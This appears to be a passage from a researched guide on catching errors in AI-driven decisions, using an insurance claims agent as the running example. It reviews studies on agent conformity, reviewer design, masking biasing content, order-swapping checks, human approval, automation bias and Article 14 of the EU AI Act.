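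Agents have even more influence when they all agree. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer a question, then showed them six invented peer answers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

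The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference. The peers also gave no reasons, so a model had little to help it recognise the right answer. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B changed 95.5% of its right answers, while Gemma-2-9B changed only 18.4%.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found much less conformity. Twelve openly available models adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers in 13.3% of cases on average, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step. Labels also affected conformity, which was 16.7% when the peers were said to belong to the model's own group and 7.6% when they were said to belong to another. In one version, the groups were simply called Blue and Green.

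An error can also gain support as agents repeat it. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents answered a question about how spiders behave near people. Four began with the right answer, and no agent was more than 63% confident. The other three suggested that the spiders were heading for the nearest cover. The agents received no new evidence, only repetitions of this explanation, but by the third round the group had settled on the wrong answer. One agent that had started out right was 80% confident in the wrong answer.

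The same could happen with a claim. One agent proposes €4,100 with a plausible reason, a second adopts it, and a third sees that two models agree. Suppose the third initially considers €4,100 and €3,200 equally likely, and treats the others as independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. It would then give €4,100 a probability of 84% (odds of (0.7/0.3)²). Since the second agent only copied the first, it should be 70%. Qu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models follow peers more readily when the peers seem confident, so a confidently worded mistake is likely to spread further.

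### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer can read the claim file alone, the file and the proposed sum, or both of these and the agent's stated reasons. If it reads only the file, it makes its own decision without being influenced by the €4,100, but it cannot identify where the agent went wrong. If it also sees the proposed sum, it can check that figure but may anchor on it. Reading the reasons might help it find a mistake, such as treating a fire in another home as comparable, but might also persuade it to repeat the mistake.

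*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how much background a reviewer should get. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts) in which Song had planted 150 errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, the measure also used for the bias detectors described earlier.

| What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new conversation | 28.6% |
| The work and the original request, in a new conversation | 23.8% |
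| The full conversation | 27.1% |
| The full conversation and a first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically clear. The evidence does not show that a new conversation is better than a single review in the old one. The best arrangement found 27% of the planted errors, and about two-thirds of its objections did not match any of them. Some of those objections may have been about real flaws that Song had not planted, so the true rate of false alarms could be lower.

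The original request did not help in this experiment, but a claims reviewer needs the policy and the invoice to check a payment. The insurer can have the reviewer decide the claim from the file first, then show it the proposal and the reasons. The insurer should leave out job titles and other signs of authority. When the six peers in Qu and colleagues' experiment were divided and one had a label such as "team leader", models abandoned 20.6% of their right answers, up from 15.6% without the label.

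### Medical teams of models

Medical experiments have tested these designs on decisions closer to real work. In 2024, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues), an early example, used GPT-4 Turbo to play every member of a hospital team. One agent, told to make quick assumptions, gave a first diagnosis. A second acted as devil's advocate, a third played a senior doctor who pointed out possible biases, and a fourth summarised the discussion. The first agent then named its two most likely diagnoses.

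The team worked through each of 16 cases five times, all of which real doctors had misdiagnosed. None of the 80 first diagnoses was right, but after discussion 61 of the final answers (76%) included the right one. In one case, a report described a young woman's chest X-ray as showing nothing acute, and the agent first diagnosed a blood clot in the lung, but after discussion the team correctly identified a collapsed lung.

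The improvement is partly due to scoring, because the first answer contained one diagnosis and the final answer contained two. The devil's advocate took part in every version of the team, so its contribution is unknown. More importantly, every first diagnosis was wrong, so the devil's advocate was always right to object, and Ke and colleagues could not measure how many correct diagnoses a discussion would make wrong.

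Suppose an agent gets 88.4% of diagnoses right, and a team corrects 76% of the wrong ones. By the net-change formula, the team would still lower accuracy if it changed more than about 10% of the correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested an agent on 551 hospital cases involving seven conditions. Adding a critic to challenge the agent's list of possible diagnoses lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%, a net loss of about seven correct diagnoses. These overall figures do not show how many diagnoses the critic corrected and how many it made wrong.

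*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, a broader comparison that includes agents with extra tools, also found little benefit. The agent systems beat the best single model by 0.5% to 8.9%, but the differences were not statistically significant. One family of systems used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the model it was built on.

A team can also discard a right answer that one of its members gave. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which three agents examined a brain scan for enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Only one agent was right. The agent in charge noted the disagreement and the importance of expertise in imaging, but followed the majority without checking the scan again.

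*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) measured how often discussion causes this kind of loss. Three agents answered medical questions, read a shared report and answered again. When one agent had been right and the other two had agreed on a wrong answer, the first agent switched to it in 59% to 72% of cases. More answers were unanimous after the discussion, but unanimity was a weaker sign that they were right.

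Agreement is more informative when the answers are produced separately. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent five times on each case, without the critic. In the 49.4% of cases where the diagnoses were most consistent, the agent was right 98.9% of the time. An insurer that uses agreement to decide which claims to send to a person should therefore record each model's answer before the models discuss the claim.

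## Repeating the decision with the case presented differently, and applying fixed rules

Different models often make the same mistakes, so an insurer may do better to keep the model and change its input. If the claims agent proposes €4,100 when the letter mentions the neighbour's €9,000 and €3,200 when it doesn't, a program can detect the difference without asking a model whether it was biased. The insurer can remove the €9,000 figure before the agent decides, have the agent decide several versions of the case, or have ordinary code do the calculation.

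### Removing the trigger

Masking hides a trigger from the agent. A program could replace "€9,000" with "[amount of another claim]" and leave the rest of the letter unchanged. Opinions and emotional wording are harder to find than numbers, so a model may have to rewrite them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instructs a model to remove stated opinions and signs of status or identity but keep every fact the task needs. A fresh copy of the model then answers the neutral version, and comparing its answer with the original one shows how much the removed material affected the result.

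Lyu and colleagues developed a method that finds biasing sentences and rewrites them. On questions where such sentences had been planted, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.3% to 89.8% in medicine and from 50.0% to 94.0% in law. A single rewrite without the search for biasing sentences lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the legal questions from 55.8% to 48.3%. As in the finance test, the planted sentences were easy to delete, but biasing content will be harder to remove from many letters.

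The largest real-world use of masking involves human decisions. California requires prosecutors to make a first decision on charges from a police report without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, their program that uses language models to mask these details. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of 1,067 test reports, 98.2% contained at least one such detail before masking and 3.3% did afterwards.

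Even complete masking leaves clues to a suspect's race. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a statistical model could tell reports about white and non-white suspects apart within a county, measured by AUROC (0.5 is guessing). The score was 0.82 with all the information, 0.70 without the details that the law covers, and 0.63 when locations, hairstyles and eye colour were also removed. The researchers deliberately kept some clues, such as a victim's exact words in dialect, because a prosecutor may need them. The scores measure the information left in the reports, not whether charging decisions became fairer.

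Masking can also remove evidence, and the effect depends on whether the task needs the hidden details. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small test of privacy software, a model judging the answers preferred those based on the unmasked request 75% to 80% of the time. In *Redakto* (2026), masking personal details barely affected how well programs predicted human rights violations from court cases.

Bose found that gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors when it knew the answer but gave answers close to them when asked about invented quantities. This may be rational, because the anchor was the only evidence it had. If the neighbour's €9,000 had paid for an identical floor ruined by the same pipe, the insurer should not hide that figure.

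### Deciding several versions of the same case

The insurer can keep all the evidence and test whether the decision survives a change in presentation. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take the triggers that paired tests have flagged, and choose changes that leave the right answer the same. For example, reverse the options, describe a floor as "20% damaged" instead of "80% intact", or replace a high anchor with a low one.
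2. Write the versions. A choice between two options needs two. With more options, rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. To test two triggers together, combine every form of one with every form of the other.
3. Run each version in a new conversation, so that no run can see another's answer.
4. Compare the results. Choices agree if they are all the same, and payments agree if the highest and lowest differ by no more than a set tolerance.
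5. If the results agree, release the original proposal. If they do not, average them, take the majority or refer the case.

When the agent's answers conflict, referring the claim is usually the safest response. If the agent's choice between two builders' quotes changes when the quotes swap places, there is no majority, and choosing either answer is a guess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual rule for comparing models' answers, which is to record an inconsistent verdict as a tie, but an insurer still has to hire one of the builders. Averaging works for probabilities and payments, but only if the different versions of the case push the result equally far in opposite directions.

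Testing more versions of a case reveals more biases but also raises more false alarms, because results can differ by chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), models compared the same two answers ten times with nothing changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5% of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 76% to 82%. Suppose each run has a 3% chance of a random error, and no two errors match. Two runs will then agree 94% of the time (0.97²), but six will agree only 83% of the time (0.97⁶). With six runs, the check would refer 17% of claims even if the agent had no bias.

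### A claim decided six times

For the burst-pipe claim, the insurer writes three versions of the neighbour's payout and puts the documents in two orders. It allows a difference of €50 between proposals. The results here are invented.

| Neighbour's payout in the letter | Letter first | Invoice first |
|---|---|---|
| €9,000 (original) | €4,100 | €4,100 |
| €900 | €2,900 | €3,200 |
| No amount given | €3,200 | €3,200 |

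The proposals differ by up to €1,200, so the program refers the claim. Paying the average, €3,450, would give the policyholder €250 too much. The most common proposal, €3,200, is correct, but it appears in only three of the six runs, which is not a majority. The table also shows the claims handler that the proposal rises and falls with the neighbour's payout.

If the three payouts used as anchors had been €7,000, €9,000 and €11,000, all six proposals would probably have been too high, and neither an average nor a majority could have corrected them. But the extra anchors only help decide whether to refer the claim, so they don't have to be centred on the right sum, unlike two anchors shown to the agent together.

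The extra runs are cheap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs of $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.31 for Claude Haiku 5.5. At those prices, six runs on each of 1,000 claims would cost about $44 with Sonnet or $2 with Haiku, though long files with photographs would cost more. If the check refers 100 of those claims to a handler and each takes €15 of the handler's time, the referrals cost €1,500. The insurer should therefore worry more about unnecessary referrals than about the price of another run.

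### Order swapping in model judges

The best evidence on this check comes from models that judge which of two answers is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that when the order of the answers was reversed, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts for 25.3% of pairs and the small Llama-3-8B for 76.2%.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran 18 automated judges in both orders. Their results for 350 difficult questions with known answers let readers calculate the error rate among verdicts that stayed the same.

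| Judge | Wrong in the original order | Verdict changed when reversed | Wrong among unchanged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.0% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 24.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.6% | 12.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 0.9% | 6.3% |

The check would flag 59 of Gemini 3 Flash's 84 wrong verdicts, along with 27 right ones. It would flag only 2 of GPT-6 Astra's 24 wrong verdicts, because that model made nearly all its errors in both orders. A strong model's consistent verdicts may therefore be no more reliable than its verdicts in general.

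Lukassen and colleagues also found little position bias in recent language models. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts beyond chance for five models from 2026, compared with 37% and 21% for two older models. The models in their study wrote a short explanation before each verdict and those in the table did not, which may be one reason why Gemini 3 Flash still changed so many of its verdicts.

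Averaging the two orders improves accuracy less than referral does. Of the 18 judges, only Gemini 3 Flash clearly became more accurate, by 6.1 percentage points on a subset of 270 difficult questions. Lukassen and colleagues tried averaging on eight decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points, with twice as many model runs. Averaging also removed the position bias, which had persisted when the models were told to ignore the order.

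Referring uncertain cases to a stronger model can improve accuracy. Li and colleagues asked JEV, a cheap decision model, to judge each pair in both orders, and accepted its verdict if its average confidence was at least 90%. GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. On 1,610 pairs, JEV alone was right 90.9% of the time, GPT-6 Astra alone 92.5% and the combination 93.4%. The combination referred 31.5% of pairs to GPT-6 Astra and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone. On two harder sets of questions, matching GPT-6 Astra's accuracy required referring 74% of pairs.

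An insurer could save computation by running each case once and referring it if the model's confidence is low. This would have caught 92 of the 95 pairs on which JEV changed its verdict. But Gemini 3 Flash's confidence had been at least 90% in 98 of the 152 verdicts it changed, so an insurer would have to test this method on its own model. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) proposes predicting such changes from a model's internal activations in a single run, which requires access to the model itself.

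Swapping the order of the answers cannot reveal a bias that is present in both orders. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The tone moves with the answer, so it affects the verdict in either order. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, in which case part of the drop was justified. An insurer worried that angry letters affect its model's decisions needs to run the same case again with the letter rewritten in a neutral tone.

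### Random anchors in a simulated 6G network

Another idea is to vary the anchor at random. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation of 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks. Two agents running a small language model negotiated how to share 60 MHz of radio bandwidth. One represented mobile broadband, which had to keep delays below 50 milliseconds, and the other represented urgent traffic, which had a limit of 10 milliseconds. Using less bandwidth saved energy.

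Each agent opened by requesting either the smallest bandwidth that was sufficient in a simulator (a fixed anchor) or a value drawn at random from a range around it (a random anchor). Over 200 trials, random anchors raised the median energy saving from about 12% to 17.5%, with a peak of 25%. Broadband delays also rose, from about 10 milliseconds to as much as 25, but both services stayed within their limits.

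Chergui and colleagues attribute the savings to reduced anchoring, but the random opening requests were also usually lower than the fixed one. According to the formula in their code, this was true of about 90% of the random openings for broadband and nearly all of those for urgent traffic. The experiment did not test a lower fixed opening, which might have saved just as much energy. The program also chose each opening and told the model to repeat it exactly, so the experiment provides little evidence about anchoring in the model's own judgment.

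Random anchors would not suit the claims agent without further checks. A single random payout in the letter would replace a constant error with an unpredictable one. Averaging many runs would help only if the random payouts averaged the right sum. The agent's €4,100 is about 16% of the way from €3,200 to €9,000. If the agent always moved that share of the way towards the payout in the letter, random payouts between €1,000 and €9,000, which average €5,000, would still cause an average overpayment of about €280.

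The tutorial also recommends re-evaluating a decision from several starting points. This is closer to the six-version check, but the experiment did not test it.

### Calculators and written rules

In the burst-pipe claim, the agent can read the invoice correctly and still propose the wrong sum. The insurer can instead have the agent fill in a form with only the invoice total, the policyholder's share and any earlier payment for the same damage, then use ordinary code to subtract the last two from the first. The form has no field for the neighbour's €9,000, so that figure can affect the result only if the agent enters it in the wrong field.

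Code that calculates the exact payment protects against anchoring better than code that sets a maximum. A maximum of €3,200 would block the proposed €4,100 but allow €2,900, so a low anchor could still cost the policyholder €300. Code can also estimate the probability of fraud by using Bayes' rule to combine the region's fraud rate with the agent's report of whether a description is vague.

Even when code applies a fixed rule, the model must supply the right inputs. Li and colleagues asked models to grade 150 multiple-choice replies, either directly or by extracting the chosen option for code to compare with the right answer. With extraction, JEV's agreement with the existing labels fell from 91.3% to 86.0%, a difference that could be chance, and GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 87.3%. Moving the comparison to code did not improve agreement, perhaps because reading the reply was harder than comparing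 the answers. An insurer can have the agent extract the figures from several versions of a file and refer the claim if the figures differ.

Rules also fail on cases their writers did not foresee. Walia and colleagues' older masking program, from 2019, relied on text patterns and automatic name recognition. Without the adjustments it needed for each police department, it missed at least one name in 95.5% of test reports, compared with 2.1% for bc2. The written instructions for bc2 also had gaps, and its first version often missed abbreviations such as "B/M", which gives a person's race and sex. Fixing these and other gaps reduced the share of reports with a missed detail from 30.0% to 6.7%, though the team measured this on the same reports that had revealed the problems.

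A payment rule can have the same kind of gap. If the form has no field for the €500 that the neighbour's insurer already paid towards the floor, the code will calculate €3,200 instead of €2,700 in every version of the case. The insurer can reduce this risk by having the agent list every payment mentioned in the file, and by referring the claim if a listed payment might concern the same damage but fits no field.

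## Having a person approve the decision

The insurer can have a claims handler approve each proposal before it pays, because a person may notice a fact that fixed rules miss, such as the €500 that the neighbour's insurer already paid towards the floor. In several experiments, however, people who consulted an AI accepted most of its wrong answers. The number of errors they caught depended partly on whether they formed their own view first and whether they found out about their mistakes.

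### What a person adds and needs

A claims handler can use knowledge from outside the file. The handler may know that a certain surveyor writes "partly ruined" when he suspects hidden damp, or can phone the plumber and ask. A handler can also take responsibility for the payment, so the policyholder has someone who can explain and correct it. A person's errors may also differ from a model's, whereas two models often make the same ones. This last advantage is weaker against anchoring, because people anchor too, and the handler sees both the neighbour's €9,000 and the agent's €4,100.

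To add any of this, the handler needs the original letter, invoice and policy, since the agent's summary may omit the line that exposes its error. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also lists skills, experience, motivation, time and the ability to disagree as things the reviewer needs. A handler with 120 claims in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, enough to check a subtraction but not to phone a plumber.

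Giving a reviewer the authority to refuse does little if refusing takes much more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they had a favourable view of AI. A correction should therefore not require a form and a manager's signature if approval takes one click.

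Handlers also need to know how their past approvals turned out. A policyholder who receives €900 too little will complain, but one who receives €900 too much probably won't, so handlers who learned only from complaints would come to pay too generously. The insurer has to audit a random sample of approved claims and show the handlers the results.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

Three experiments at the Wharton School showed clear automation bias. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which they had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting the chatbot's answers uncritically.

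In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

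These results suggest that a handler's review could add more errors than it removes for an insurer whose agent is usually right. People who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers, but also 7.3% of its right ones. If a handler did the same with 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, the handler would correct at most 20 and replace about 66 right ones with wrong ones. A real handler should do better, because subtracting €300 from an invoice is much easier than these puzzles.

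Pay and feedback together made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and 7.8% of the right answers, compared with 12.4%. The experiment did not test pay and feedback separately, so it does not show how much each contributed.

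In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered the share of puzzles that people solved without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which was 74.6% of the time without it and 72.3% with it.

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer. Declining matters because a handler should be able to say that a file is too unclear to settle. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied it in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model in the study almost always got wrong.

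When people could ask the AI, "I don't know" and similar replies fell from 36% to 6% of answers in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The other three experiments also tested paying people for accuracy, with 10 cents for a right answer, a 10-cent deduction for a wrong one and nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Measure | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | AI with payment |
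|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| | Right | 28% | 10% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | "I don't know" | 32% | 2% | 8% |
| | Right | 28% | 11% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | "I don't know" | 35% | 1% | 7% |
| | Right | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Across these three experiments, access to the AI without payment cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People must have given up some answers they would have got right alone. Average confidence, measured only in the first experiment, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

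Paying people made them ask the AI less often when they had the choice, and raised their accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. They still declined to answer far too rarely. In all three experiments, paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, but would have lost nothing if they had said "I don't know" every time.

An AI that is almost always wrong is an extreme case. It is usually sensible to accept proposals from a claims agent that is right 90% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop declining proposals to the same extent when the advice is good.

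Professionals may also be more careful with tasks from their own field. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also had experts doing realistic tasks, but their evidence for the bias was much weaker.

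Even so, professionals can approve nearly everything. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Of the prisoners it rates as high-risk, 18% go on to reoffend. Agreement this frequent gives little assurance that anyone is checking the ratings. It does not prove that officials approved many mistakes, because the 3.2% covers ratings of every level and a prisoner can be riskier than most without reoffending.

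### Reviewing biased recommendations

Bias in hiring is hard for a human reviewer to catch, because an AI can favour one group while each of its shortlists looks reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five job candidates in four minutes. Four candidates were equally qualified, two white and two from another group, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. A simulated AI recommended some of the candidates. The analysis covered 1,526 of these choices.

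Without AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With a moderately biased AI, their choices showed about the same bias as its recommendations. For well-paid jobs, people chose a white majority about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the non-white candidates. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even people who rated them as poor.

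People seemed about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype if they took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie and did not produce a worse hire, but it passed the AI's bias on to the final decision. A reviewer who sees a single shortlist cannot tell that the system favours the same group on hundreds of others. To find that out, an employer has to run paired tests and compare results across groups. This gap in human review is serious because many employers rely on it. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring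 tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Professionals followed AI recommendations much less closely in an experiment on hiring and lending, but the bias still affected their decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper from the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicants had performed well.

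Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants were told that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

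Participants chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap between the grades was fairly large. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. An insurer therefore cannot assume that handlers who often disagree with its agent are protecting it from bias. They may reject good proposals and still adopt some of the bias in those they accept.

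In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on how decisions turned out.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

The usual screen shows the machine's assessment first, with one button to confirm it and another to change it. The alternative is to hide the machine's figure of €4,100 until the handler has entered their own. The insurer pays if the two sums match. Otherwise, the handler sees both and decides again with the documents at hand.

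Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments with simulated court cases to test whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants with the help of a supposed AI, which contradicted the witness testimony in the last case. Its wrong assessment made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment.

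Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, also measured what happens when the advice is good. The experiment split 240 trainee teachers into three groups, one of which worked without AI. The other two received six sound and six misleading recommendations on classroom problems, and one of these groups judged each problem before seeing the advice. When the advice was misleading, judging first multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.91 and cut the odds of copying the advice in full by 60%. When the advice was sound, judging first multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.82 (95% interval 0.60 to 1.13), so it may have reduced accuracy slightly or not at all.

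A small loss of accuracy when the agent is right would matter to an insurer, because most of its agent's proposals are right. Suppose handlers who see the proposal before judging a claim get 40% of claims right when the proposal is wrong and 80% when it is right. With Yan's odds, judging the claim before seeing the proposal would change these rates to 56% and about 77%. Over 1,000 claims with 100 wrong proposals, the handlers would get 16 more of those 100 claims right, but about 30 fewer of the other 900. At the upper end of Yan's interval, they would get more claims right in both groups. The insurer has to measure the effect with its own staff, using a realistic share of wrong proposals.

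Judging first also takes longer, because the handler has to assess the whole claim and the agent then saves little work. An insurer could use this method only for large payments, or ask the handler to commit only to the figures that decide the claim, such as the invoice total and the policyholder's share.

### Explaining each approval

An easier way to slow handlers down is to require a written reason for every approval. The closest evidence comes from experiments that made people stop and think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites one in which people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. The most effective versions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

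According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Having the AI explain its answer is a less reliable measure. Five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. The burst-pipe claim meets this condition if the agent points to the invoice total and the clause on the policyholder's share. A fluent paragraph about the severity of the damage does not make the sum easier to check.

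The insurer should therefore ask the handler for specific details, such as the invoice total, the deduction and the source of any other amount in the calculation. Handlers can fill a general "reason" box by pasting in the agent's explanation. Even a short form that takes 30 seconds per claim would add more than eight hours of work per 1,000 claims.

### Reviewing only flagged claims

An insurer can use the tests described earlier, such as repeating a decision with the documents in another order, to select the claims that most need a person's review. Reviewing 1,000 claims would cost €15,000 if each took €15 of a handler's time. By reviewing only the flagged claims, the insurer could spend part of the savings on giving the handler more time for each one.

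Suppose a quick look at all 1,000 claims catches 30 of the 100 wrong proposals. If the insurer instead carefully reviews only 200 flagged claims, which contain 60 of the wrong proposals, and catches 80% of those, it corrects 48. The other 40 go through unseen, so the insurer should still audit a random sample of unflagged claims.

The flag can also affect a person's judgment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied clinicians whose AI withheld its prediction when it was likely to be unreliable and told them so. This partly protected their decisions from the AI's errors. But when the AI withheld its prediction, the clinicians missed significantly more conditions than without AI and so undertreated patients, especially if they had not used AI at work before.

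Simulations of such systems usually assume that people decide these cases as they would have without AI, but this experiment contradicts that assumption. Some clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A claims handler could likewise take "no proposal" to mean the claim is weak, and underpay it. Stating the reason for the flag, such as "the proposal changed when the documents were in another order", might prevent this, but the insurer would need to test whether it does.

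### Planting known errors

An insurer can measure a handler's attention directly by adding claims to the queue with proposals it knows are wrong. Suppose it plants 30 such errors among 600 claims and the handler catches 18. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 75%. The 30 extra claims cost €450 in handling time at the same rate. The insurer also needs a program that prevents any of them from being paid.

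The planted errors should come from real mistakes, including anchored payments with plausible explanations. A handler who catches every €32,000 payment that should have been €3,200 may still approve €4,100 when €3,200 is correct. The insurer should also plant claims whose proposals are known to be correct, because otherwise a handler who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

There is no direct evidence that planted errors improve decisions on AI proposals. The closest result comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people who received pay and immediate feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers. Planted errors make immediate feedback possible because the insurer already knows the right sum. They also make errors more common in the queue, so handlers may check more carefully during a test than in a normal week. Planting a few errors at all times would give a more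 realistic estimate than an occasional large test.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used in recruitment and credit scoring. The Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an agent that settles household claims would probably fall outside it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in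 Annex I.

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
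- stop the system safely.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not change much, since the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed the generic AI as often as the fair one despite a warning. A company that wants effective oversight will also have to change the order of steps, the time reviewers have and the feedback they receive.

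Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

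As with models, a second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each accepted 80% of wrong identifications, roughly the rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, both would accept 64% if their errors were independent, and up to 80% if the same convincing matches misled them both. Article 14 does not require either person to compare the faces before seeing the system's answer, but the experiments on judging first suggest that both should.

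## Working out whether a check does more good than harm

Warnings, reviewing models, fixed rules and claims handlers all fix some wrong decisions and spoil some right ones, so an insurer can compare them by the same three rates: the base error rate p, the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d.

### The break-even point

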